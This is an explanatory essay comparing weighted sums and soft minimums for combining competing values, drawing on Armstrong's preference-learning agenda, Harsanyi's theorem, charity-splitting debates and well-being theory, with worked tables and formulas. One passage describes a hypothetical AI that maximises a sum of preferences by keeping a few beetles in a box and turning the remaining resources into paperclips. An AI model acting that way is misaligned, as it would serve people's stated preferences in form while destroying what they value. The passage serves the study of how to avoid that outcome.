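# Weighted sums and soft minimums: combining values when you want some of each

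## Two ways to combine values that compete

A person who holds several values can seldom serve all of them fully, because the time, money and attention that go to one cannot go to another. To choose, the person needs a rule for ranking the options that takes all the values into account. One rule is to add the values up, counting some for more than others. Another is to improve whichever value is served worst. The two rules often lead to the same choice, but they differ when adding up would have the person abandon one value completely.

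Stuart Armstrong, who works on how AI systems could learn what people want, illustrated the two approaches with his own values in a short online post in March 2019. He values reducing existential risk (roughly, the risk that humanity dies out or loses its future for good) and reducing poverty, which compete for his effort. He is comfortable giving each a weight, adding them up and maximising the total. He would accept working on only one of them, because his effort would then go where a little more of it does the most good. He also values being generous and reading interesting books, which compete too. He would object to never reading again or never being generous again, so for these he would rather maximise something like a smoothed version of the minimum of the two. He would want the weights set so that he very probably does some of each over longer periods, though not necessarily every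 week.

This is one man's report of his own attitudes, and not everybody shares the first of them. Anecdotally, many donors who say they want to do the most good still prefer to split their money between charities. But the two examples make it plausible that somebody can accept the total neglect of a value in one conflict and refuse it in another without being obviously confused. A theory of how to combine values has to explain that difference or show that it is only apparent.

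### The terms

An option is anything a person might choose, such as a job, a donation or a way to spend a week, and a value score is a number that measures how well an option serves one value. If the values are generosity and reading, every option has two value scores. Each value also has a weight, a fixed number that sets how much a point on that value counts relative to a point on another. The weighted sum multiplies each value score by its weight and adds the results. When options are ranked this way, one that scores zero on reading can still come first if its generosity score is high enough.

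The strict minimum scores an option by its worst-served value and ignores the others. Suppose one option scores 5 on generosity and 5 on reading, and another scores 5 and 9. Both have a strict minimum of 5, so they rank level. This is hard to defend, because the second option is better for reading and no worse for generosity. It also violates the Pareto condition, which requires an option to rank above another if it is better for one value and worse for none. A weighted sum meets this condition as long as every weight is above zero.

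A soft minimum is a smooth function that stays close to the strict minimum but still responds to every value. If a person's reading has fallen far behind her generosity, the soft minimum depends mostly on her reading, and if the two are about level, it depends on both. Several formulas do this, but not all of them meet the Pareto condition.

The frontier is the set of options at which a person cannot serve one value better without serving another worse. Someone who spends an evening staring at the wall when she could have been reading is not on her frontier. A corner solution is a best option at which at least one value gets nothing. It gets its name from its position on a graph with generosity along one axis and reading along the other, where it sits at the end of the frontier, on an axis. A good has diminishing returns when each further unit of it adds less than the one before. The first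 hour of reading in a busy week may matter a great deal to a person, and the thirtieth hardly at all.

### Ten hours a week

Suppose a person has ten free hours a week to divide between generosity (such as helping a neighbour or volunteering) and reading. Each hour adds one point to the score for that activity. Generosity has a weight of 0.6 and reading 0.4. Every division that uses all ten hours is on the frontier, because more time on one activity then means less on the other.

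| Hours of generosity | Hours of reading | Weighted sum | Strict minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.6 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 | 5 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.4 | 2 |
| 0 | 10 | 4.0 | 0 |

Moving an hour from reading to generosity takes 0.4 off the weighted sum and adds 0.6, for a net gain of 0.2. The gain is the same for every hour moved, so a person who maximises the weighted sum spends all ten hours on generosity and none on reading, which is called a corner solution. A person who maximises the strict minimum spends five hours on each, since any other division leaves one of the two scores below 5. The weights don't affect this second result because the strict minimum, as defined here, does not use them.

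### Preferences about the world and about oneself

Armstrong thinks his two conflicts differ because they involve different kinds of preferences. Preferences about existential risk and poverty concern how the world goes, and he calls these world preferences. Preferences about generosity and reading concern the sort of person he wants to be, and he calls these identity preferences. He hopes that every human preference, including preferences about which preferences to have, will fit into one of these two categories, and he suggests that each category may need its own method of combination.

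One of his examples shows the difference well. A person may want to understand how black holes work, and may also want some humans to understand them. A physicist on another continent can satisfy the second wish, but the person has to study black holes herself to satisfy the first. The same distinction applies to giving money. If a stranger pays to mend a poor family's roof, that reduces poverty as much as if the person had paid for it herself, but she has not been generous.

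In *Mysteries, identity, and preferences over non-rewards*, from the same month, Armstrong points out that identity preferences also appear in ordinary entertainment. In most murder mysteries he would rather not know the killer at the start, and when he plays a game of hidden information for fun he does not want to see all of it. Many people watch sport live, but far fewer watch old matches whose results they know. The killer is the same person whether or not the viewer knows it, so these preferences are about the viewer's own state of mind. Armstrong thinks that reducing them to the pleasure of finding things out solves only part of the problem, since anyone trying to maximise that pleasure would still have to control what the viewer knows.

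The distinction suggests why total neglect is tolerable in one of Armstrong's conflicts and not in the other, though he does not give this reason himself. Other people will keep working on poverty if he stops, but nobody else can do his reading for him. Spending no effort on poverty is therefore a corner solution in his effort but not in the result, while spending none on reading is a corner solution in both.

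Whether a preference is about oneself is at best a clue to whether neglecting it completely would be acceptable. A person who wants her country to have both wilderness and cities has a preference about the world, but she could still object to any plan that left no wilderness. Another person might happily give up chess for the piano, even though both are part of who he is.

Armstrong needed the distinction for a larger research agenda. The Future of Life Institute's podcast episode *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019) introduces the agenda as a kind of inverse reinforcement learning, a family of methods in which an AI system infers what people want instead of receiving a finished list of goals. The agenda starts from people's mental comparisons between two situations that differ in one respect, such as being rich rather than poor, and each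 comparison has a strength. The aim is to combine a great many of these comparisons into a single utility function, which assigns every possible outcome a number that is higher the more the person prefers it.

The agenda's default for conflicting preferences is a weighted sum. The procedure groups similar preferences, extends them to cover all situations, puts them on a common scale, and then weights and adds them. Armstrong expects the adding to produce compromises automatically, because people's preferences are very rarely directly opposed. His example is an altruist with murderous tendencies, who could do charity work and play aggressive online games.

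A life of charity and gaming is a good example of when adding up works. It scores well on both values, so its total beats that of a life devoted to either one. The person with ten hours a week has no such option. Each of her hours goes to one value or the other at a constant rate, so the weighted sum gives no compromise. Armstrong's expectation therefore depends on whether the frontier includes middle options that serve both values nearly as well as the extremes serve one.

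The agenda allows an exception for identity preferences. Armstrong regards them as more fragile than other preferences and says the procedure could combine them with a smooth minimum instead of a sum. But he also says that the person's own mental exchange rate between preferences should ultimately determine how they combine, and that this ought to make it possible to treat both kinds the same way. He still keeps the two kinds separate in the design as a precaution, even if people's actual preferences do not divide so sharply.

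A passage in *Very different, very adequate outcomes* notes that pushing one preference to its maximum tends to drive the others to extreme values, and that people seem to mind losing something they value much more than they welcome gaining it. It concludes that a weighted mix of preferences, or a smooth minimum of them, captures what people want better than any single preference does. That is probably right, but the passage presents the two rules as if either would keep a person away from the extremes. With ten hours to divide and constant returns, the weighted mix leads to an extreme.

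### A different rule or a better description

Suppose the person with ten hours a week dislikes the answer that gives all ten hours to one activity and none to the other. She might conclude that adding is the wrong way to combine generosity and reading, or that the scores were wrong. One point per hour implies that the tenth hour of reading does as much for her as the first, which is true for hardly anybody. If the scores had diminishing returns, a weighted sum could also divide the week between the two, though that might not fully answer her complaint.

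It is hard to say which of these conclusions Armstrong's agenda favours. *Full toy model for preference learning*, which works through the agenda with a deliberately simple agent, includes a case close to his second conflict. The agent is a robot that sorts blue eggs and red cubes from a conveyor belt into bins, alongside a counterpart doing the same job in the same room. Before the work begins, the robot gives equal weight to objects that it will sort and objects that its counterpart will sort, so its utility function at that stage is a plain sum of the two robots' scores. Halfway through, its answers about what it values depend on the tallies. While it is behind, it gives high priority to its own sorting, because it wants to contribute at least as much as its counterpart. Once it has drawn level, it no longer cares who sorts the next object. The toy model represents these later answers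 by a smoothed minimum of the two scores.

The formula doesn't match the description exactly. Under a strict minimum, a robot that had pulled ahead would gain only from its counterpart's sorting, but the description makes it indifferent. The minimum does capture the urgency of catching up. The comment that follows matters more for the dispute: identity preferences are of the same type as standard ones and are only more complicated to define, because they are not linear. The value of one more sorted object depends on how many objects each robot has already sorted. On this view, a more complicated utility function can represent the sort of being someone wants to be, without a special rule. A soft minimum is one convenient form for that function.

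The toy model also explains how the simpler description could arise. Before it starts, the robot may wrongly believe that its later preferences will amount to a plain sum. If it has a strong preference for going by its later judgement, the agenda's procedure corrects the mistake and uses the smoothed minimum. People can make the same mistake. Someone planning her year in January might sincerely say that two hours of generosity are worth three of reading, whatever she has done so far, and discover in November, after months without a book, that she no longer thinks so. Her mistake was in forecasting that the weights would stay fixed, rather than in adding the values.

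A defender of the soft minimum as a separate rule can accept all of this, since people do misdescribe their values. But the defender must also claim that even when the scores correctly record what each hour does for each value, adding them up would sometimes give the whole week to one value, and that the person would be right to reject that plan.

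## The case for a weighted sum

A person who maximises a weighted sum may put nothing towards one of their values. Defenders of the rule usually accept this, and they think it is plainly right for some choices. Their clearest example is a person of ordinary means who gives money to charity.

### One person's share of a large problem

In his Slate column *Giving your all*, the economist Steven Landsburg (1997) argues that people who give for the sake of the recipients should give everything to one charity. Suppose a donor sends $100 to the aid organisation CARE rather than to the American Cancer Society because she judges that CARE will do more good with it. When she has another $100 to give, that judgment still holds, because her first gift made no noticeable difference to the number of hungry children. Landsburg contrasts this with leisure. Two hours of golf meet much of a person's need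 for exercise, so it makes sense to do something else afterwards.

Landsburg also offers a test. Suppose the donor plans to give $100 to CARE today and $100 to the cancer society tomorrow, then learns that Landsburg is giving $100 to CARE. She probably would not respond by giving today's $100 to the cancer society instead. But his $100 does as much for CARE as hers, so if his gift is no reason to switch to the cancer society, neither is her own, unless part of what she wants is to have given to both.

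The mathematics is short. Let x, y and z be the funds that three charities already hold, and let U(x, y, z) be how good the donor thinks the result is. She adds Δx, Δy and Δz, which together make up her budget. If these amounts are small beside the existing funds, U rises by approximately

Δx·U₁ + Δy·U₂ + Δz·U₃

where U₁ is the gain from one more dollar for the first charity, and so on. The gains per dollar hardly change over the range of her gifts, so she does best by putting the whole budget where the gain is largest. Uncertainty about what the charities will do with the money changes the size of the gains but not the reasoning.

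Whether a donor is small enough for this depends on the charity. The test in *Dialogue on donation splitting* is whether any amount within her budget would make a further dollar less valuable at the best charity than at the second best. That could happen if the best charity's main programme needed only another $50,000. A small gift can also have a special effect, for example when an organisation's political influence depends on how many members it can claim.

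Many donors would say they care about several problems. *Should you only donate to one charity*, a page by the effective-giving organisation Giving What We Can, argues that one of those problems will be the most pressing at any given time. If everyone gave to the best charity, donors would meet its needs and then move on to the next, so the total would spread across charities even though each person gave to one.

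This is a strong argument about charity, but it supports the weighted sum less than it might appear to. Landsburg himself says it doesn't apply to leisure. He also allows that a donor who cares about her own acts of giving, rather than about what the charities receive, will probably want to spread her money. Her gifts to each charity start from zero, and the first one makes a large difference. Armstrong's wish to be generous and to keep reading is much closer to this case than to famine relief.

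The argument also holds when U is not a weighted sum. A donor who cares only about the worse-funded of two charities, one with $60 million and the other with $80 million, is maximising a strict minimum, and she too should give her entire $200 to the one with $60 million. Landsburg's reasoning shows that a small contributor should usually give everything to one cause, whichever rule she applies to the world as a whole. So the fact that one person gives nothing to a cause is no evidence against using a weighted sum.

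In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak defends splitting on different grounds. In her example, a donor has $200 for charities A and B. Each $100 does 2 units of good if the charity is effective and 1 if it isn't. If A is effective with probability p and B with probability q, the expected good is 2 + 2p from giving everything to A, 2 + 2q from giving everything to B, and 2 + p + q from splitting. The last figure is halfway between the other two, so a donor who maximises expected good never strictly prefers to split.

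Buchak thinks a reasonable person may give extra weight to the worse outcomes. Suppose exactly one of the two charities is effective, and each is equally likely to be it. Splitting then yields 3 units for certain, while backing one charity yields 2 or 4. A cautious donor might treat the 50 per cent chance of the extra 2 units as a 25 per cent chance. Backing one charity is then worth only 2.5 units to her, so she splits.

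James Snowden (2019), in *Should we give to more than one charity?*, rejects this kind of caution where other people's welfare is at stake, though he treats choices about one's own life differently. He accepts that some reasons to split donations are realistic, but thinks the best of them apply to large grant-making institutions, not typical donors. Snowden (2015), in *Does risk aversion give an agent with purely altruistic preferences*, had already reached the same conclusion for a single decision, but added that some short-term caution may be sensible if it keeps a donor motivated to give later.

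Even if Buchak is right, her donor has one value, doing the most good, and isn't trying to have some of each of several values. She splits her donation because she doesn't know which charity does more good, and she would stop if she found out. But the dispute also matters for a more ambitious argument for adding, which relies on expected utility throughout.

### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi published a theorem relating a society's ranking of options to its members' preferences. The same mathematics applies to one person with several values, if each value takes the place of a member. The options must include gambles, such as a coin toss between a week of volunteering and a week of reading.

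The theorem has three premises:

- **Expected utility for each value.** The value score of a gamble is the average of the scores of its possible outcomes, with each outcome counted in proportion to its probability. From the point of view of that value, a higher average is better.
- **Expected utility for the whole.** The person's overall ranking also follows a score that averages in this way.
- **The Pareto condition over gambles.** If one gamble is better than another for some value and worse for none, it ranks higher overall. If the two are equally good for every value, they rank level.

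It follows that the overall score is a weighted sum of the value scores, with every weight above zero, plus a constant that doesn't affect any choice. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (Nascimento, 2026) describes how the weights depend on the form of the Pareto condition. If the person accepts only the part about ties, the overall score is still a weighted sum, but some weights may be negative. If she also accepts that an option at least as good for every value is at least as good overall, no weight is negative, though some may be zero.

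A simple case shows why the theorem holds. W(g, r) is the overall score of an option that scores g on generosity and r on reading, with W(0, 0) = 0. Two gambles each depend on a coin toss. The "one or the other" gamble gives either full generosity and no reading, (10, 0), or the reverse, (0, 10). The "both or neither" gamble gives either (10, 10) or (0, 0). Nobody with ten hours a week can reach (10, 10), but the person can still rank it.

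From the point of view of generosity, both gambles offer an even chance of 10 and an even chance of 0. The same is true of reading. The Pareto condition therefore requires the person to rank the gambles level, and expected utility for the whole turns that into an equation:

½W(10, 0) + ½W(0, 10) = ½W(10, 10) + ½W(0, 0)

Since W(0, 0) is zero, W(10, 10) equals W(10, 0) plus W(0, 10). The same reasoning works for any other pair of scores, so the overall score is always the sum of a part for generosity and a part for reading. Each part also rises at a constant rate, which is that value's weight. An option that scores (5, 0) is as good for each value as a coin toss between (10, 0) and (0, 0), so W(5, 0) must be half of W(10, 0). The same argument with other probabilities covers the other scores.

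This sketch assumes there is an option for every combination of scores. That keeps the proof short, but Nascimento's version of the theorem doesn't need this assumption.

The two gambles also show that a person who prefers some kind of minimum has to give up the Pareto condition over gambles. Suppose she scores each outcome by its worst-served value and then averages the scores. "One or the other" averages 0, because one value gets nothing however the coin falls, and "both or neither" averages 5. She therefore strictly prefers "both or neither", even though it is no better for generosity or for reading.

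She could instead average each value first and then take the minimum. Both gambles then score 5, which satisfies the Pareto condition. But she now scores (10, 0) and (0, 10) at 0 and a coin toss between them at 5. Expected utility for the whole forbids this, though Peter Diamond defended a preference of this kind in his reply to Harsanyi. Anyone who uses a soft minimum with any real sharpness must also give up either the Pareto condition or expected utility for the whole.

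Allowing small breaches of the Pareto condition does little to escape the theorem, as Nascimento's own result shows. Suppose that when one gamble is at least as good as another for every value, the person may still rank it lower overall, but by no more than some amount ε (epsilon). Then her overall score stays within ε/2 of some weighted sum with no negative weights. Conversely, if her score is that close to such a sum, the breaches are no larger than ε. On an overall scale from 0 to 1, for example, breaches of at most 0.1 keep her score within 0.05 of a weighted sum everywhere.

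The strict minimum breaks the condition by a large amount. With scores from 0 to 10, a person who averages the minimum of each outcome puts "both or neither" 5 points above "one or the other", which is half the scale. The closest weighted sum, half of generosity plus half of reading minus 2.5, misses her score by 2.5 points at each of (0, 0), (10, 0), (0, 10) and (10, 10). A soft minimum close to a plain average breaks the condition only slightly, but it also gives little of the protection that a soft minimum is meant to give.

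The theorem is the strongest argument for adding, because each premise is attractive on its own. It has limits when the parts are values rather than people. Members of a society have preferences between gambles, but a value such as generosity has none, so the person who holds the values has to judge how good a gamble is with respect to each one separately, and she may have no settled answer. The theorem also doesn't help in choosing the weights.

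More importantly, under Harsanyi's conclusion she adds value scores, not hours. If, considering reading alone, she prefers a certain five hours to a coin toss between ten hours and none, then five hours must score more than half as much as ten. Her reading score therefore has diminishing returns, and maximizing a weighted sum of such scores may well lead her to divide her week among several activities. Harsanyi's conclusion is compatible with a varied life, although it doesn't guarantee one.

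### Compromise once the values share a scale

Armstrong gives a more practical reason to expect variety. In an example from population ethics, which concerns how to compare worlds with different numbers of people, he imagines someone who cares about total wellbeing and equality, and who also wants a theory that fits her reactions to cases from history and fiction. He puts these preferences on a common scale, where 1 is the best she could expect to achieve for a preference and 0 is the worst, and adds them with similar weights. The sum favours worlds that do well on all of them. A large gain in wellbeing can outweigh a little more inequality, but the sum mostly rules out worlds that maximise one preference and do very badly on the rest.

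Without a common scale, a preference that the person barely holds could outweigh the others just because its score varies over a huge range. Armstrong concedes that this way of setting the scale has no especially good properties, but he thinks the alternatives have none either.

Some simple arithmetic supports his view. Suppose a person has a thousand values with equal weights, each scored from 0 to 1. A plan that serves one value perfectly and leaves all the others at 0 has a total of 1. A plan that achieves only one per cent of the maximum for every value has a total of 10, so when there are many values, a compromise that serves each of them only slightly can still score higher than a plan devoted to one.

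But a common scale cannot produce a compromise by itself. Suppose the thousand values share one fixed budget, and each gains in proportion to its share. An equal division gives each value 0.001, for a total of 1, which is the same total as spending everything on one value. If one value has even slightly more weight than the others, the weighted sum is highest when that value gets the whole budget. The person with ten hours still spends all of them on generosity, even after generosity and reading are both put on a scale from 0 to 1. Whether she divides her time depends on how much of one value she has to give up to get more of the other, and on how that rate changes as she moves hours between them.

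### The shape of the frontier

The table gives three versions of the ten-hour week. Each cell lists the generosity score first and the reading score second. In the straight version, every hour adds one point. In the outward version, the score for an activity is the hours spent on it multiplied by ten, then square-rooted, so early hours count most. In the inward version, the score is the hours squared, then divided by ten, so later hours count most, as they might for someone who takes a long time to get absorbed in anything.

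| Hours of generosity and reading | Straight | Bulging outward | Bending inward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 | 10, 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 8, 2 | 8.9, 4.5 | 6.4, 0.4 |
| 5 and 5 | 5, 5 | 7.1, 7.1 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| 2 and 8 | 2, 8 | 4.5, 8.9 | 0.4, 6.4 |
| 0 and 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 0, 10 |

Every row is efficient in all three versions, but the weights work very differently.

On the straight frontier, suppose generosity has a weight of 0.49 and reading 0.51. The person spends all ten hours reading, for a total of 5.1. If the weights swap, she spends all ten on generosity. At exactly 0.5 each, every division has a total of 5, so all are equally good. A tiny change in the weights therefore moves all ten hours from one activity to the other, and no weights make five hours of each the single best plan.

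On the outward frontier, the best plan changes gradually as the weights change. With equal weights, she spends five hours on each activity. With a weight of 0.6 on generosity, she spends about 6.9 hours on it and 3.1 hours on reading. With a weight of 0.8, she spends about 9.4 hours on it and 0.6 hours on reading. She can make any division the best one by choosing the weights, but to end up with no reading at all she has to give reading a weight of zero. Nascimento mentions this kind of exception, in which an option is efficient but no set of strictly positive weights selects it.

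A bulge does not always keep a person away from the corners. The square root does, because it makes the first few minutes of any activity extremely valuable. Suppose instead that each activity earns one point per hour in the first hour, and that the rate falls steadily to half a point per hour by the tenth. Once generosity has more than two-thirds of the weight, its tenth hour adds more to the total than the first hour of reading would, so she never reads, even though both activities have diminishing returns.

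On the inward frontier, no weights make a mix of the two activities the best choice, even though every mix is efficient. Five hours of each scores 2.5 and 2.5, for a total of 2.5 whatever the weights, while the better of the two extremes always totals at least 5.

Engineers run into the same limit. In *Novel insights into Pareto fronts in multiobjective topology optimization*, De Weer, Sigmund and Eichfelder (2026) study programs that decide where to place material in a structure, where lightness competes with stiffness and strength. They explain that positive weights always lead to an efficient design, and that suitable weights can reach every efficient design on a frontier that bulges outward, but miss some designs where the frontier bends inward. In their experiments, the frontiers often consisted of segments from different families of designs, with jumps and inward bends. Varying the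 weights then produced clusters of similar designs with gaps between them.

The method that De Weer and colleagues found most robust resembles a strict minimum. It fixes a reference point and a direction of improvement, then improves whichever objective is furthest behind. An engineer can reach every efficient design by changing the reference point, which is an advantage over adding. Human choices may have the same structure. A life built around a demanding career and a life built around a family might each allow smooth trade-offs, but the set of options might bend inward where the person would have to switch between them.

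A defender of the weighted sum has a good answer for the ten-hour week. If scattered hours achieve so little, the person should alternate between a week of generosity and a week of reading. She then averages 5 on each value instead of 2.5, so the compromise that no weights would select was worse for both values than a plan she had overlooked. Gambles between the extremes have the same effect on expected scores, which is why the frontier never bends inward in Harsanyi's setting. However, alternating only straightens the frontier. At equal weights, a person who adds will be indifferent between alternating and either extreme, and at any other weights she will choose one of the extremes. Some choices also allow no alternation. A bridge, for example, can have only one design.

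### A few beetles in a small box

One objection to adding came from a commenter on Armstrong's population ethics example, who imagined an AI system that maximises the sum of many weak preferences. If each preference gains from resources at a constant or rising rate, the system picks one and spends almost everything on it. It still satisfies any preference that takes very few resources. If people slightly prefer not to wipe out all beetles, for example, the system keeps a few beetles alive in a little box and turns the remaining 99.99 per cent of resources into paperclips, or whatever else satisfies the chosen preference. Armstrong agreed that this was a problem and said he thought a soft minimum was better than a sum on this issue.

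Landsburg's argument doesn't apply to a system that controls all the resources. A small donor can leave other causes to other people, but if the system neglects the beetles, nobody else has the resources to look after them.

The usual reply is that the scores misdescribed what people value. Anyone who finds the box horrifying probably wanted beetles to live in the wild, in large numbers and many species, and a score that reaches its maximum with a small box leaves all of that out. Suppose instead that the beetle score rises with the square root of the share of resources that beetles receive, while the paperclip score rises in proportion to its own share. With equal weights, the best plan now gives a quarter of the resources to beetles. It scores 0.5 for beetles and 0.75 for paperclips, for a total of 1.25, while paperclips alone would score 1.

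This reply seems right for the beetles. A soft minimum would not have helped them, because the faulty score already rated the box as perfect for them. It would have helped the many other preferences that got nothing, and the reply is less convincing for those. Whenever people dislike a result, a defender of adding can say that the scores must have been wrong. If the scores can always be revised in this way, the weighted sum is compatible with any choice.

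Harsanyi's premises give a way to check the scores. Suppose the person with ten hours a week thinks about reading alone and finds five hours for certain exactly as good as a coin toss between ten hours and none, and suppose the same holds for generosity. Then one point per hour was the correct score for both, and with weights of 0.6 for generosity and 0.4 for reading, the sum is still highest if she never reads. If she refuses to give up reading, a defender of adding has to say either that she is making a mistake or that she left another value, perhaps a balanced life, off the list.

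## The case for a soft minimum

A person may also refuse to give up reading, whatever the weighted sum favours, because she sees generosity and reading as parts of one life. She may think that how much an extra hour of generosity improves that life depends on how much reading is already in it. If so, there is no fixed rate at which she should exchange one for the other. A soft minimum shifts the rate in favour of whichever value is behind.

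### Parts of one life

The philosopher Thomas Hurka (1987) defended a view of this kind in *The Well-Rounded Life*. He was writing about perfectionism, the theory that a good life consists in developing human excellences such as knowledge and achievement. He argued that, other things being equal, a balance between these excellences is itself good. He thought that people of modest talents could have the same proportions in their lives as Leonardo da Vinci, the obvious model, and that this would give their lives "an intrinsically desirable shape".

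Hurka (2019), in *On 'Hybrid' Theories of Personal Good*, gives a more exact account, in which one good is worth more relative to another when a person has had less of it. Somebody who has had much more pleasure than knowledge gains more from a little extra knowledge than from a large increase in pleasure. Hurka admits that an immense amount of pleasure could still, in theory, make up for having no knowledge at all. Balancing therefore makes a mixed life best for most people in most circumstances, but it doesn't rule out that a one-sided life could be better.

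Supporters of the view usually compare two lives. Hammerton, in *Well-Being and Meaning in Life*, describes an exceptional moral leader who has little time for knowledge, art or close relationships, and a person with moderate achievements in all four areas. He stipulates that the two lives contain the same total amount of goods. If only the total mattered, they would be equally good for the people living them, but the rounded life seems better. He adds that a little more imbalance hardly matters in a balanced life but does more harm in one that is already lopsided.

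It is hard to know how much weight to give this reaction. Nobody has a clear idea of what equal totals of moral leadership and friendship would look like, and a reader who pictures equal hours instead may favour the rounded life even if she values lives by a weighted sum. *The Elements of Well-Being* points out that a modest achievement can benefit a person more than a difficult one when it brings more pleasure, teaches her more or helps her friendships. Some of the appeal of a varied life may also come from side benefits like these, which a careful weighted sum would already count.

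A stronger claim is that some goods have little or no value on their own. Derek Parfit suggested that knowledge without any enjoyment of it might have little value, as might enjoyment of worthless things, but that knowledge and enjoyment of it together might have a great deal. This is an example of what G. E. Moore called an organic unity, a whole whose value differs from the sum of the values its parts would have alone.

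But Hurka's criticism of Parfit's suggestion shows that it is poor evidence for a soft minimum. A person who reads poetry while enjoying a massage has both a worthwhile activity and a pleasure, but she lacks the whole that Parfit had in mind, which requires pleasure in the poetry. A soft minimum depends only on the amounts of the two goods, so it gives her the same value as someone who reads the same poetry and takes equal pleasure in it. Hurka also thinks that an attitude which fits its object may be good in itself, in which case the value of the whole could be a plain sum. Generosity and reading are even less connected, since most people can enjoy a novel without having helped anyone that day, so the case for combining them with a soft minimum has to rest on the value of balance between them.

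### The last potato

Economists represent a person's trade-offs with indifference curves, each joining combinations she likes equally well. In *Political Argument*, the political philosopher Brian Barry (1965) applied these curves to principles such as equity and efficiency. He illustrated the idea with an exchange of potatoes for grapes.

In *Inegalitarian Biocentric Consequentialism, the Minimax Implication and Multidimensional Value Theory* (2005), Alan Carter imagines having three potatoes for his main course and no grapes for dessert. He would give up one potato for five grapes, but he might want twenty for the second. He might refuse any number of grapes for the last potato, because he doesn't want a meal that is only dessert. A weighted sum cannot reproduce this pattern if each potato and each grape has a constant score, since five grapes would then be enough for every potato.

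Carter thinks people weigh environmental values in the same way. Many environmentalists would say that no gain to humans could make up for certain losses of natural ecosystems, and many of them would also say that no gain to ecosystems could make up for certain losses to humans. On a graph, the indifference curves flatten out towards each axis without reaching it. The best option is where the highest attainable curve touches the frontier. Carter uses this to reply to critics who say that a theory with several basic values cannot give definite answers.

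Carter's main target is theories that maximise a single value, and he doesn't survey what environmentalists believe. His example also goes further than Hurka's view. Hurka allows that a vast amount of one good could compensate for the absence of another, which Carter's curves rule out.

### The exponential soft minimum

Let g be the score for generosity and r the score for reading. Their weights are a and b, which are both positive and add up to one, and β (beta) is the sharpness, a positive number. The most useful soft minimum is

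S = −(1/β) · ln( a·exp(−βg) + b·exp(−βr) )

In this formula, exp(x) means e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and ln, the natural logarithm, is its inverse. The formula turns each score into a penalty, exp(−β × score), which is large when the score is low. It then takes the weighted average of the penalties and converts that average back into a score. Each additional value adds a term inside the brackets.

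When β is close to zero, exp(−βg) is approximately 1 − βg. The average penalty is then about 1 − β(ag + br), and its logarithm is about −β(ag + br). So S is approximately ag + br, the weighted sum.

For large β, suppose that reading is behind, so r is less than g. Taking exp(−βr) outside the brackets gives

S = r − (1/β) · ln( b + a·exp(−β(g − r)) )

The number in the brackets lies between b and 1, so S is never below the strict minimum, r, and never more than ln(1/b)/β above it. This gap approaches zero as the sharpness, β, increases. With a weight of 0.4 on reading, the gap is at most 0.92 points at sharpness 1 and at most 9.2 points at sharpness 0.1.

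Because of the same bound, a life with no reading can't score more than 0.92 at sharpness 1, no matter how generous it is.

The marginal weight of a value is how much S rises for each small increase in that value's score. For generosity it is

a·exp(−βg) / ( a·exp(−βg) + b·exp(−βr) )

which is generosity's share of the total penalty. Reading's marginal weight is the remaining share. Both are always positive, so the exponential soft minimum meets the Pareto condition for options with certain results. For gambles, Harsanyi's theorem still forces the person to give up one of his premises.

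Dividing generosity's marginal weight by reading's gives (a/b)·exp(−β(g − r)), the rate at which she would give up reading for generosity. When the scores are equal, this rate is the ratio of the weights, a/b. At sharpness 1, it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 for each point by which generosity exceeds reading. With weights of 0.6 for generosity and 0.4 for reading, and scores of 8 and 2, a small increase in reading raises the soft minimum about 270 times as much as the same increase in generosity. At sharpness 0.1, it raises it only about 1.2 times as much.

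This formula can reproduce all three of Carter's choices about his meal while keeping the points for each item constant. Each potato gets one point and each grape a quarter of a point, with equal weights and a sharpness of 1. Three potatoes and no grapes score 0.64, and two potatoes with five grapes score 1.56, so he makes the first exchange. Trading the second potato for another five grapes would lower the score to 1.49, but trading it for twenty would raise it to 1.69. Without the last potato the score can't exceed 0.69, so no number of grapes is enough to replace it.

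It also leads to some refusals that seem too strict. Suppose the person with generosity and reading starts with 5 points of each, at sharpness 1 and with the same weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The indifference curve through (5, 5) flattens out at about 4.1 points of reading, so no amount of generosity would persuade her to let her reading fall to 4, even though she would still have most of her reading left. Carter's diner refuses a trade only when it would take the last potato. Somebody who wants to protect her last few hours of reading, but not her fifth, needs a much lower sharpness or a different formula.

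### Ten hours at different sharpness levels

The table returns to the ten-hour week, with one point an hour and weights of 0.6 for generosity and 0.4 for reading.

| Hours of generosity and reading | Weighted sum | Soft minimum, sharpness 0.1 | Soft minimum, sharpness 1 | Strict minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 6.0 | 4.8 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 8 and 2 | 5.6 | 5.2 | 2.9 | 2 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5 |
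| 2 and 8 | 4.4 | 4.0 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 0 and 10 | 4.0 | 2.9 | 0.5 | 0 |

To find her best division, set the two marginal weights equal, because an hour moved from one activity to the other then makes no difference. With g hours of generosity and 10 − g of reading, this means

a·exp(−βg) = b·exp(−β(10 − g))

Taking logarithms of both sides and rearranging gives

g = 5 + ln(a/b) / (2β)

The logarithm of 0.6/0.4 is about 0.405. At sharpness 1 she spends 5.2 hours on generosity and 4.8 on reading, and at sharpness 0.1 she spends 7.0 and 3.0. Below a sharpness of about 0.04, the formula gives generosity more than the ten hours she has, so she spends all ten on it.

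A soft minimum therefore guarantees some of each value only if it is sharp enough, and the sharpness needed depends on the weights. If generosity had a weight of 0.9 and reading 0.1, she would stop reading at any sharpness below about 0.22.

It also depends on how much time she has. Because she gives generosity extra weight, she spends ln(a/b)/β more hours on it than on reading, however long her week is. At sharpness 0.1, the difference is about four hours. With a hundred free hours, she would spend 52 on generosity and 48 on reading, but with only four she would never read. Someone who chose her sharpness during a quiet year could find that it no longer left her time to read when she became busy.

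A sharp soft minimum can also pick a compromise on the inward frontier, where later hours count most and adding always leads to an extreme. At sharpness 1, the best division there is about 5.25 hours of generosity and 4.75 of reading, which scores 2.5, compared with 0.9 for ten hours of generosity. At sharpness 0.1, ten hours of generosity scores 4.8, so she chooses the extreme again. Alternating weeks would still beat both plans, so this advantage matters mainly for choices she can make only once.

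### The formula in Armstrong's post

The formula that Armstrong wrote down in 2019 is different. It starts from an average in which each score counts in proportion to exp(−score), so that the lower score counts for more, and then multiplies each part by its weight:

A = ( a·g·exp(−g) + b·r·exp(−r) ) / ( exp(−g) + exp(−r) )

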